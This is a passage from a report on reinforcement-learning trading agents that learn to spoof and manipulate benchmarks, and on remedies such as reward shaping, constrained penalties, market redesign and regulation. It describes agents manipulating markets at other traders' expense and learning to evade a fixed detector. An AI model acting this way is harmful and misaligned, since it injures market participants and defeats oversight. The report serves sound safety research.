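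Reranking also leaves the agent's estimates of spoofing profits in its table, so the agent would probably spoof more if someone switched the detector off. Byrd took the technique from research on story-based games. In that research, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021) combines the task reward with a separate signal from a language model that classifies behavior as acceptable or not.

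Researchers also use reward shaping just to speed up learning. Cheridito and Weiss (2026), in *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, use a type called potential-based shaping, which does not alter the best policy. It assigns a number Φ to every state and adds

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

to each reward. If Φ is zero at the end, the discounted additions cancel out except for the starting value, which is the same whatever the agent does. This kind of shaping cannot deter spoofing, because a policy that was best before remains best afterwards.

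It could, however, remove the incentive that discounting creates when a reward includes open positions. In the earlier example, a plan to push the price up scored above zero because its paper gain of 0.25 came before the loss from selling. If the basic reward is realized profit, Φ is the paper profit on the open position, and γ = 0.9, the agent loses 0.025 for each step it waits with that paper gain. The additions to the reward cancel by the time the agent has sold everything, so the plan's total score is negative, which is correct because the round trip loses money.

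### What the guided agents earned

The table shows average results per simulated day, in dollars. The third column gives the average loss of each of the nine slower traders that read the order book. The restricted agent could not post waiting bids or cancel orders.

| | Detector score | Agent's profit | Loss of each slower book reader |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted agent | 0.000 | 405 | 1,776 |
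| Fixed spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | 158,853 |
| Unguided agent | 0.755 | 61,764 | 756,587 |
| Agent with shaped reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | 86,130 |
| Agent with action reranking | 0.043 | 21,871 | 83,964 |

Both methods cut the detector score by at least 90%, but the guided agents earned only about a third as much as the unguided agent did with bids of 2,500 shares. With bids of 1,500 shares, the unguided agent earned 120,997, about six times as much as the guided agents. Guidance also eliminated the unguided agent's rare but very large losses, perhaps because the guided agents posted fewer false bids that other traders could fill.

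The shaped reward never makes spoofing a loss, but a rough calculation shows why it could still change the agent's behavior. Scaled by its average score, the unguided policy's profit of 61,764 is worth about 15,100. That is still 37 times what the restricted agent earned, and the score would have to exceed 0.993 to bring the scaled profit below the restricted agent's. But the guided policy's profit, scaled in the same way, is worth about 18,500, so the agent had a third option that gave a higher reward than spoofing once the detector had reduced the reward. Without that option, the same formula would probably have left spoofing as the best choice.

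The calculation uses averages, but the shaped reward applies a separate score to each profitable sale and leaves losses at full size. The unguided agent's score is also an average over all bid sizes. If its score was similar for bids of 1,500 shares, spoofing would be worth about 29,600 after scaling, more than the guided policy is worth. The success of shaping may therefore depend on bid size.

The size of a subtracted penalty would have had to depend on the size of the bids. To make the unguided policy less profitable than the restricted agent, a designer would have to subtract about 81,000 times the score from each day's profit with bids of 2,500 shares, and about 160,000 times the score with bids of 1,500. A designer who set the penalty after testing only the larger bids would have left spoofing highly profitable with the smaller ones.

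### A low score can still go with large losses

Byrd concludes that the guided agents made respectable profits without learning to spoof. Byrd acknowledges that this conclusion treats spoofing and a high detector score as the same thing. The other traders' losses are less reassuring.

Each of the slower book readers still lost about $84,000 to $86,000 a day with a guided agent in the market, compared with about $1,800 with the restricted agent. Together, the ten readers lost almost $800,000 a day with the guided agent and $14,000 with the restricted one. The $800,000 loss was about 89% smaller than with the unguided agent, but still more than half of what the readers lost to the fixed spoofing rule, which was designed to spoof and had a score of 0.842.

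The guided agents may still have spoofed occasionally. The shaped-reward agent's score was about a tenth of the unguided agent's, and the readers lost about a ninth as much, roughly as expected if it spoofed a tenth as often. Reranking fits this explanation less well, because it reduced the score to about a seventeenth but the losses only to a ninth.

The readers cannot tell whether a bid is sincere, so they might also have lost money because of large bids that the agent really wanted other traders to fill. Their losses would then come from a poor forecasting method and would not be evidence of manipulation. Byrd does not report how often the guided agents cancelled their bids, or whether they tended to do so just after selling. Those figures would help to distinguish the two explanations. Testing an honest strategy that uses waiting bids would also help, since Byrd's fixed honest rule never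 posts any. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the guided agents' profit honest trading could explain.

The same detector was used to train and evaluate the agents, so a low score is weaker evidence than it would be from an independent test. Training against a fixed detector can teach an agent to evade the detector instead of avoiding the behavior the detector is supposed to recognize.

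Byrd similarly points out that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognizes, and recommends combining several detectors. Regulators could encourage or require trading firms to do this. The combination would help most if the detectors made different mistakes, since several networks trained on the same hand-coded spoofer might all miss the same tactics. More detectors also mean more false alarms. If five detectors each wrongly flag 2% of honest sequences, and their errors are independent, almost 10% of honest sequences will trigger at least one detector.

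Byrd also suggests developing parts of this combination with simulations of how other traders react. One part could measure the effect of an agent's orders as well as their appearance. Rerunning the same day in ABIDES without the agent's unfilled bids would show how much those bids moved the price and how much they cost traders who read the order book. A large order placed in good faith can have these effects too, so the measure would work better alongside a detector than alone.

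### Letting the penalty adjust itself

A designer who sets a fixed penalty has to guess how profitable manipulation will be. Constrained reinforcement learning avoids this by limiting the unwanted behavior and adjusting the penalty during training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method. Each action has a reward r and a separate cost c, which could be 1 for an order sequence that a detector flags and 0 otherwise. The agent must maximize its expected total reward while keeping its expected total cost at or below a cap d.

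The training program turns this into an ordinary problem by giving the agent the reward

r − λc

where λ is the penalty weight. After each round of training, the program updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + step size × (measured cost − d)

The weight, λ, cannot fall below zero. It rises while the agent exceeds the cap and falls while the agent is below it. Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the "price" of exceeding the cap.

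Suppose an agent can earn 400 a day by trading honestly or 20,000 a day by manipulating the market, which produces 40 flagged sequences a day. The cap is an average of two flagged sequences a day, the step size is 1, and the agent switches immediately to whichever strategy pays more after the penalty. Manipulation is worthwhile until the penalty weight λ reaches 490. Starting from zero, λ rises by 38 on each day of manipulation and passes 490 after 13 days. The agent then trades honestly, and λ falls by 2 a day until manipulation pays again. From then on, the agent manipulates on one day in twenty and averages exactly two flagged sequences a day, which meets the cap.

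The program found the necessary penalty without knowing the profit from manipulation in advance, but the agent never stopped manipulating completely, because a cap on the expected cost allows manipulation up to that cap. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy under such caps may have to choose at random between actions, which here would mean manipulating 5% of the time. If the cap were zero, the penalty weight would never fall, and the agent would eventually stop manipulating for good. But if honest trading also set off occasional false alarms, the weight would keep rising until the agent stopped trading.

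The swings in the example are a known problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) regulates the weight much as a thermostat regulates temperature, and estimates outside disturbances to reduce the swings. Steadier training would make violations more predictable, but it would not change what the cap permits or correct a bad measure of violations. If the program counts only what a detector flags, the agent receives no penalty for manipulation that the detector misses, however high λ rises.

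### Applications to trading rules

Researchers applied constrained reinforcement learning to markets in 2025 and 2026, but no published experiment appears to have used an adjustable penalty to stop a trading agent from spoofing, running pump-and-dump schemes, or manipulating a benchmark.

In *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) train an exchange's system for matching buyers and sellers, with caps on unequal treatment of different groups of orders. To reduce swings between violation and overcorrection, their method aims below each cap and widens this safety margin after a violation. On Nasdaq data, the system broke its caps 2.5% of the time and kept about 96% of the throughput it would have had without them. That violation rate might be acceptable for a fairness target, but a trading firm could hardly accept it if the violations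 were illegal orders.

*Risk-Sensitive Option Market Making with Arbitrage-Free eSSVI Surfaces* (2025) penalizes a market maker for quoting option prices that would let others make a riskless profit. The agent chooses part of the penalty weight itself. A lower weight always raises its immediate reward, so it has a reason to choose a higher one only if doing so improves its later rewards. This design would be risky for penalizing manipulation, because the agent profits from the behavior the penalty is meant to discourage.

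The closest work to trading compliance is Borjigin and He's *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (2025). Their agent has to sell 100,000 shares in a day on two simulated exchanges. It may account for at most 10% of each exchange's volume in any minute, must not offer shares too far below the market price, and must not trade with itself. Borjigin and He describe this as a constrained problem but train the agent with fixed penalties of half a cent times the size of a violation. They also add a shield, a program that changes or rejects an unsafe action before it takes effect (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

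Over 100 test days, an agent trained with the penalties but without a shield broke the rules an average of 1.7 times a day and took up to 15.3% of a minute's trading volume. The agent with the shield never broke them. Its selling costs were 2.15 hundredths of a percent, compared with 2.05 for the other agent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The violation counts may be unreliable, because the published results also list zero violations for a strategy that tried to sell everything at once and took almost all of the volume.

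The penalties probably failed because they did not meet the deterrence condition. If the size of a violation is the number of excess shares, the agent gains by breaking the volume limit whenever selling a share sooner saves more than half a cent. In another test, Borjigin and He switched the shield off partway through the day. When trading volume jumped soon afterwards, the agent sold about 20% of that minute's volume, twice the limit.

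The rules in this experiment cover only part of what a manipulator might do. A volume limit makes it harder to push a price with large trades, but none of the three rules addresses orders placed to mislead others and then cancelled. The agent could only sell, so it could not post false bids, and the ban on trading with itself was never tested.

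## Limits on what the agent sees and does, and on how the market is built

A firm or an exchange can also remove something that manipulation requires, without changing the agent's profit motive. To manipulate a benchmark, an agent needs a reward that depends on the benchmark and the ability to trade enough to move it. Spoofing requires an order that other traders can see and that the agent can cancel before anyone fills it.

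### Leaving external holdings out of the reward

The simplest remedy for benchmark manipulation is to remove the external holding from the agent's reward. In the linear model with κ above θ/2, pushing the price then only loses money. This remedy doesn't require anyone to detect manipulation. It doesn't deter spoofing or pump-and-dump schemes, because their profit comes from trades in the manipulated market itself.

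Hiding the holding from the agent is not enough to prevent manipulation if the agent is still rewarded for the holding's gains. Suppose a firm holds 100 benchmark contracts on 70% of days and −100 on the other 30%, and the agent cannot tell which. The average holding is 40, so in the running example the agent does best to buy 40 units before every fixing, for an average profit of 0.08, compared with 0.50 if it could see the holding. If the agent is not rewarded for the holding's gains, it has no reason to push the benchmark, even when it can see the holding.

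The incentive to move the benchmark can return when the firm chooses between agents. Suppose a firm with a holding of 100 trains many agents on trading profit alone. The best policy is not to trade, but training is imperfect, so one agent still buys 50 units before the fixing and sells them afterwards, while another sells 50 and buys them back. Each loses 0.125 on its trades. With the contract included, the first gains 0.375 and the second loses 0.625. If the firm ranks its agents by this total, it keeps the first, although no agent ever received a reward for moving the benchmark. Repeated selection of this kind led Mizuta's genetic algorithm to a pump-and-dump.

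This can happen only if the agents' orders move the benchmark during testing. In a plain replay of recorded prices, the contract pays the same whichever agent is trading, so both rankings place the agents in the same order. A firm that tests in a reactive simulation or in live trading would have to leave the contract out of the ranking too.

The remedy also makes hedging harder. At the highest volatility that Tsaknaki and colleagues used, random price changes over ten steps typically move the value of 100 contracts by about 5.3, ten times the profit from manipulating. An agent that ignores the contracts leaves the firm exposed to that risk. A person or a separate program could instead set a target position and reward the agent for reaching it at a low cost relative to the price when the instruction arrived. Using the benchmark for that comparison would put it back into the agent's reward.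 Whoever sets the target could still order purchases before a fixing, but manipulation would then be somebody's decision rather than learned behavior.

The support for this remedy is mostly arithmetic, because the run of the benchmark experiment with ψ = 0 is still missing.

### Capping trades near the fixing

A limit on the agent's trading before and during a fixing restricts how far it can push the benchmark. In the running example, a holding of 100 makes it worthwhile to buy 100 units, for a profit of 0.50. A cap of 10 units still leaves a profit of 0.095, almost a fifth, because the first units bought cost the least and raise the benchmark as much as the later ones. Caps work better against large holdings. With a holding of 1,000, the same cap reduces the profit from 50 to about 1. The cap has to apply to the whole firm, since a firm could otherwise divide the purchases among several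 agents.

Honest traders also have good reasons to trade at the fixing. *Foreign Exchange Market Microstructure and the WM/Reuters 4pm Fix* (2015) estimates that trading at the 4 p.m. currency fix makes up 1% to 2% of a $2 trillion daily market, or $20 billion to $40 billion. Banks executed their clients' fix orders inside the 60-second window. Under a tight cap on trading in that window, a bank with a large client order would have to trade part of it at other times and risk getting a different price from the one it had promised.

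### Benchmarks that are harder to move

A benchmark's publisher can change how much each trade counts. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2014) treat a benchmark as an estimate of an asset's fair value, calculated from trades by people who may profit from distorting it. In their model, the publisher sees the price and size of each trade but cannot fine anyone. It chooses the weights that minimize the average squared error, knowing that traders will respond to them.

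*How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (World Economic Forum, 2014), a summary for a general audience, explains that changing how trades are weighted usually cannot remove all manipulation of a benchmark. Even where it can, doing so makes the benchmark less accurate, because the publisher has to make poor use of honest trades. Small trades should count for almost nothing, since a trader loses little by making one at a bad price. The weight should level off for large trades, so that a bank with an especially strong incentive to manipulate cannot dominate the result.

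Traders can get around weights that level off by splitting their orders. Suppose a trade's weight is the square root of its size. One purchase of 100 units has a weight of 10, while 100 purchases of one unit have a combined weight of 100. A VWAP weights trades in proportion to their size, so the total is 100 either way. Duffie and Dworczak found that if the publisher cannot detect or deter splitting, the VWAP is the best benchmark among unbiased weighted averages of this kind. In the published version (2021), they also identify the only such benchmark that is robust to a certain form of collusion between traders.

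Shearer and colleagues chose the VWAP for their simulated market because of this work, and their manipulator still profited. The results are compatible, because even the best available weighting can leave manipulation profitable. However, every trade in the simulation was for one unit, so it did not test weighting by size.

Jarrow and Li (2022) recommend the opposite. In their model, a large trader hides among many small ones. A VWAP encourages manipulation, partly because the trader has a greater effect on the price, while an equally weighted index discourages it.

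Both arguments can hold, as a small example shows. Nine honest trades of 100 units each are made at a price of 100. A manipulator then buys one unit at 110 and loses 10. The benchmark rises by 1 with equal weights but by only 0.011 with a VWAP. If the manipulator instead buys 900 units at 110, the equal-weighted benchmark still rises by 1, but the VWAP rises by 5. Equal weights are therefore dangerous where a trader can make tiny trades at odd prices, while a VWAP gives more influence to a trader who can afford large volumes.

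The publisher could also use a median, the middle price when all prices are in order. *From Means to Medians* (Hernando-Veciana, 2025) shows that the choice depends on what makes manipulation expensive. Suppose a benchmark uses five prices, all at 100, and a manipulator wants to raise it to 101. The table shows the cheapest way to do so under two assumptions about cost.

| Cost of distorting a price | Mean of five prices | Median of five prices |
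|---|---:|---:|
| The square of the distortion | 5 (raise all five by 1) | 3 (raise three by 1) |
| 10 per price, however large the distortion | 10 (raise one by 5) | 30 (raise three by 1) |

The mean is harder to manipulate when large distortions are disproportionately expensive, as they often are in ordinary markets. The median is harder to manipulate when the main expense is moving a price at all. This situation is common in decentralized finance, where programs on a blockchain carry out loans and trades and a manipulator can borrow large sums for an instant. When both costs matter, a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest prices, is typically best. Hernando-Veciana also recommends giving less weight to prices from times or markets where manipulation is cheap.

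Hernando-Veciana recounts how a trader used $10 million to inflate the price of a token on the decentralized finance platform Mango Markets, borrowed more than $116 million against it and defaulted.

### A live test of averaging

The best evidence that a redesigned benchmark reduces manipulation comes from a real market, though nobody has shown that learning agents were involved. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied a contract on Polymarket, a platform for betting on future events. The contract pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start, and nothing otherwise. It settles on a price averaged across several exchanges, and a trader can move that price by buying or selling Bitcoin.

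After the contract launched in February 2026, net order flow on Binance, the largest of these exchanges, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each period. The rise was largest when the bet was nearly even and a small price move could decide it. Dai and colleagues classified the 10% of periods with the most unusual final order flow as manipulated. They identified 821 accounts that made $8.2 million in those periods over two months and broke even in the rest. Small investors lost $7.6 million.

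In August, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price a sixth as far as before. The unusual order flow largely disappeared, and the remaining pushes no longer changed who won. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 accounts made $7.4 million in periods classified as manipulated, and in the 79 days after it they made $8,000.

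The fall in profits overstates the effect somewhat. The researchers chose accounts that had done well before the switch, so some would have done worse afterwards by chance. Press coverage in July may also have discouraged some manipulators. The change in order flow does not depend on how accounts were selected, and it supports the same conclusion.

It is less certain that all the earlier pushes were manipulation. In nearly even periods, only about a quarter of the final price movement had reversed ten seconds after the close, so some of the trades may have reflected real news.

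A learning agent might adapt to averaging better than these traders did. If part of a trade's impact lasts, the agent can raise the price throughout the averaging window by buying just before it opens. Dai and colleagues looked for traders who spread their price-moving trades over the window and found no sign of them. Buying earlier is also riskier because the price has more time to fall before settlement.

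Lengthening the contract may also help. Polymarket's fifteen-minute Bitcoin contract had the same settlement rule as the five-minute one before the switch, but final order flow rose by only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. More ordinary trading takes place over fifteen minutes, so a small push at the end is less likely to decide the outcome.

Roel Oomen and Johannes Muhle-Karbe found that a longer window for currency fixings reduces clients' costs but gives dealers more risk to manage, according to The Full FX's *FX Fixes*. Manipulators may also move to a contract with a weaker rule. The $8,000 figure covers only one contract and excludes anything the same people earned elsewhere.

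### Making false orders harder to withdraw

Benchmark design does not affect spoofing, which depends on cancelling an order before it trades. *On Detecting Spoofing Strategies in High Frequency Trading* (2020) compares buying immediately, waiting to buy, and placing a false sell order before buying. If the false order is unlikely to trade, placing it has almost no downside.

An agent that cannot cancel its orders has to accept the risk that they will be filled. Byrd's restricted agent could not cancel and did not spoof, but it also could not post waiting bids. A milder rule would require every order to stay in the book for a minimum time. In the earlier example, spoofing stopped paying once other traders filled more than one false bid in 21. If a false bid has a 1% chance of being filled each second, a five-second minimum raises the risk to 4.9%, just enough to make spoofing unprofitable.

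The same rule would hurt honest market makers. They must replace their orders whenever the price moves, and an order they cannot withdraw lets a faster trader buy from them at an outdated price. They would probably protect themselves by offering worse prices. *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman) cites research showing that traders cancel 95% of limit orders on Nasdaq and that the median order lasts less than a second.

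An exchange could charge for cancellations instead. In the same example, a fee of half a cent per cancelled share would wipe out the spoofer's $5 gain from a false bid for 1,000 shares. But a market maker that cancels 19 shares for every one it trades would pay 9.5 cents per traded share, far more than it could earn from a one-cent spread. A flat fee per order would target spoofing even less effectively, since a false bid for 1,000 shares would cost no more to cancel than an honest bid for one.

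Wang and colleagues cite some researchers who recommend cancellation fees to deter manipulation and others who warn that the fees would discourage the traders who supply liquidity, or slow a market's recovery after a crash. There is little evidence on how a learning agent would respond. Byrd's agent learned to spoof despite a small charge for every request, so a fee would at least have to be large compared with the profit from spoofing to deter such an agent.

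### Batch auctions

Frequent batch auctions would replace continuous trading with a series of short auctions, perhaps one every second. The exchange collects orders without displaying them, then picks a single price at which the most shares can trade. Suppose one trader bids $101 for ten shares and another offers ten at $99. A false bid for 1,000 shares at $97 has no effect, because nobody sees it and it is too low to trade. A false bid at $102 could change the result, but the spoofer might have to buy the shares.

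Batch auctions also remove most of the speed advantage that Byrd's agent had, because they treat all orders that arrive within the same second as simultaneous.

If an exchange that uses batch auctions publishes unfilled orders after each auction, an agent can still use them to mislead traders in the next one. Hiding the orders prevents this but leaves honest traders with less information. Traders also have to wait for the next auction, so they can't hedge as quickly. An agent can still push up the auction price with real purchases. Byrd, like Wang and Wellman, simulated spoofing in continuous trading, so their results cannot show whether an agent would find a way to spoof in batch auctions.

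### Hiding part of the order book

Wang and colleagues proposed a smaller change in 2018. The exchange keeps continuous trading but hides a fixed number of price levels, K, on each side of the book, starting with the best prices. If the highest bids are $98, $97 and $96 and K is 1, traders see only the bids at $97 and below. To make a false bid visible, a spoofer has to place it further from the price at which shares trade, where it misleads others less. With K = 1, the exchange would also hide the volumes at the best bid and ask, the two numbers García Arenas's market makers use to measure imbalance.

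The researchers simulated 64 ordinary traders, who could choose whether to read the order book, and one trader who could choose whether to spoof. They compared an open book with books that hid one, two or four price levels. Hiding levels reduced how much false orders raised prices. It also usually made spoofing less likely, and in some cases spoofing disappeared.

When the security's value moved little or moderately, hiding one or two levels of the order book raised the other traders' combined gains compared with an open book that a spoofer could exploit. But when the value moved a lot, hiding even one level did more harm than good, because orders were often out of date by the time traders could see them. The best number of levels to hide therefore depends on market conditions, which can change faster than an exchange changes its rules.

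A spoofer can look for the hidden prices by submitting small test orders. Wang and colleagues found that with price steps of one tick, the smallest possible change, a spoofer had to be allowed between 5 and 19 tests at a time to earn significantly more than it did without testing. In one market, a single test with a step of eight ticks was enough. These payoffs already include losses from accidental trades. Wang and colleagues conclude that the effort and risk of testing outweigh the gain, but their results support this less well for a learning agent. The main remaining deterrent is that frequent test orders might attract attention, which matters to an agent only if its reward includes a penalty for being caught or for sending messages.

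### Why intent is hard to prove

Market rules reduce the opportunities for manipulation, but courts still have to decide who is responsible when an agent manipulates. In the United States, this usually requires proof of intent. A human spoofer may leave messages that describe the plan, whereas a Q-learning agent leaves a table of expected rewards. A high estimate for a large bid does not by itself show whether the agent values the bid because it is likely to trade at a good price or because it misleads other buyers.

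The people who built the agent may not know how it earns its profit, because they may have asked only for profit and never checked. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) reports that about half of the financial firms in a 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used. A law that depends on knowledge and purpose can give a firm a reason not to investigate a profitable agent.

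Investigators have an advantage with software because they can rerun it. They could place the trained agent in a simulation where other traders cannot see its unfilled orders. If an order then stops being worth placing, its value must have come largely from other traders' reactions to it. This would be evidence of what the order does for the agent, but a court might not accept it as proof of intent. The result would also depend on how realistically the simulated traders behaved.

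### Rules about conduct

The alternative is to judge the orders and their effect, and to hold the firm responsible whatever anyone intended. Goldstein argues that the current approach to collusion and manipulation, which looks for intent or explicit communication, should be rethought because simulated agents coordinated without either.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation covers trades, orders and other behavior that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that hold a price at an artificial level. It specifically includes cancelled orders and algorithmic trading that have these effects, as well as any behavior that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark. For misleading signals and artificial prices, a trader has a defense if it had legitimate reasons and followed a market practice that the regulator accepts. An investigator therefore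 mainly has to examine what the orders did and whether there was a good reason for them, which does not require knowing what the agent "wanted".

Rules about conduct can catch honest traders. Cornerstone Research's *A Contextual Approach to Benchmark Manipulation Claims* notes that a pension fund concentrating its trades at the close, or an airline hedging its fuel costs, can look like a manipulator when its trades are seen in isolation. Cornerstone consults on manipulation lawsuits, so it has an interest in complicated analysis, but García Arenas's and Cartea's models also show how closely manipulation can resemble ordinary market making and selling.

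Traders' conduct can sometimes help distinguish manipulation from hedging, without access to their messages or the inside of an algorithm. Dai and colleagues considered whether the late Bitcoin trades were hedges. Once it is almost certain whether a contract will pay $1 or nothing, its value barely changes when Bitcoin moves, so it needs little hedging. Yet large orders also arrived when the result seemed almost settled. A hedger would normally build a position as the risk grew, not in the last ten seconds.

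A regulator can also require exchanges to list only contracts that are hard to manipulate. Dai and colleagues note that US law requires listed derivatives contracts to be "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and that CFTC staff reaffirmed this for event contracts in 2026. An exchange can breach this requirement even if no one proves what a particular trader intended.

### Checks before an agent trades

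EU rules already require investment firms to test trading algorithms before using or substantially changing them, to check that the algorithms do not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Firms must also monitor their trading for signs of manipulation. An agent could pass the tests on replayed prices and still manipulate a real market.

A more useful test would put the agent in a market with traders who follow trends and read the order book. The firm could also train copies of the agent with different external holdings and check whether each copy pushes the benchmark in the direction that benefits its holdings. An agent that keeps learning after approval is harder to check, since its policy changes a little with every trade and there may be no single change large enough to trigger another test.

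### What regulators have said

In April 2025, the Bank of England wrote that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used, but plausibly would be in the future. News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* reports that the Bank's financial policy committee also warned that such models might learn that periods of market stress increase their opportunities for profit. The concern is that a model's objective can reward it for causing volatility if it profits from volatility. The committee decided to monitor the risks and consider later whether further measures were needed.

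A year later, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank disagreed and said it was running scenario analyses and simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). It was also working with foreign counterparts to study how AI agents might affect trading.

That testing was to focus on herding, in which many agents buy or sell at the same time. Herding can cause a crash even if no agent gains from moving the price. Manipulating a benchmark can take only one agent, and the market may be otherwise calm. A simulation built to find herding could miss manipulation unless it also included external holdings and traders who can be misled.

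Benchmark rules leave a similar gap. After the LIBOR scandal, an international group of securities regulators published principles for benchmarks, and the EU adopted a regulation. Both call for sound governance, good data and robust methods. But Shearer and colleagues observed in 2019 that regulators had neither suggested nor required specific design features at the level of individual orders and trades. Publishers still chose the length of the averaging window and how much weight to give a small trade.
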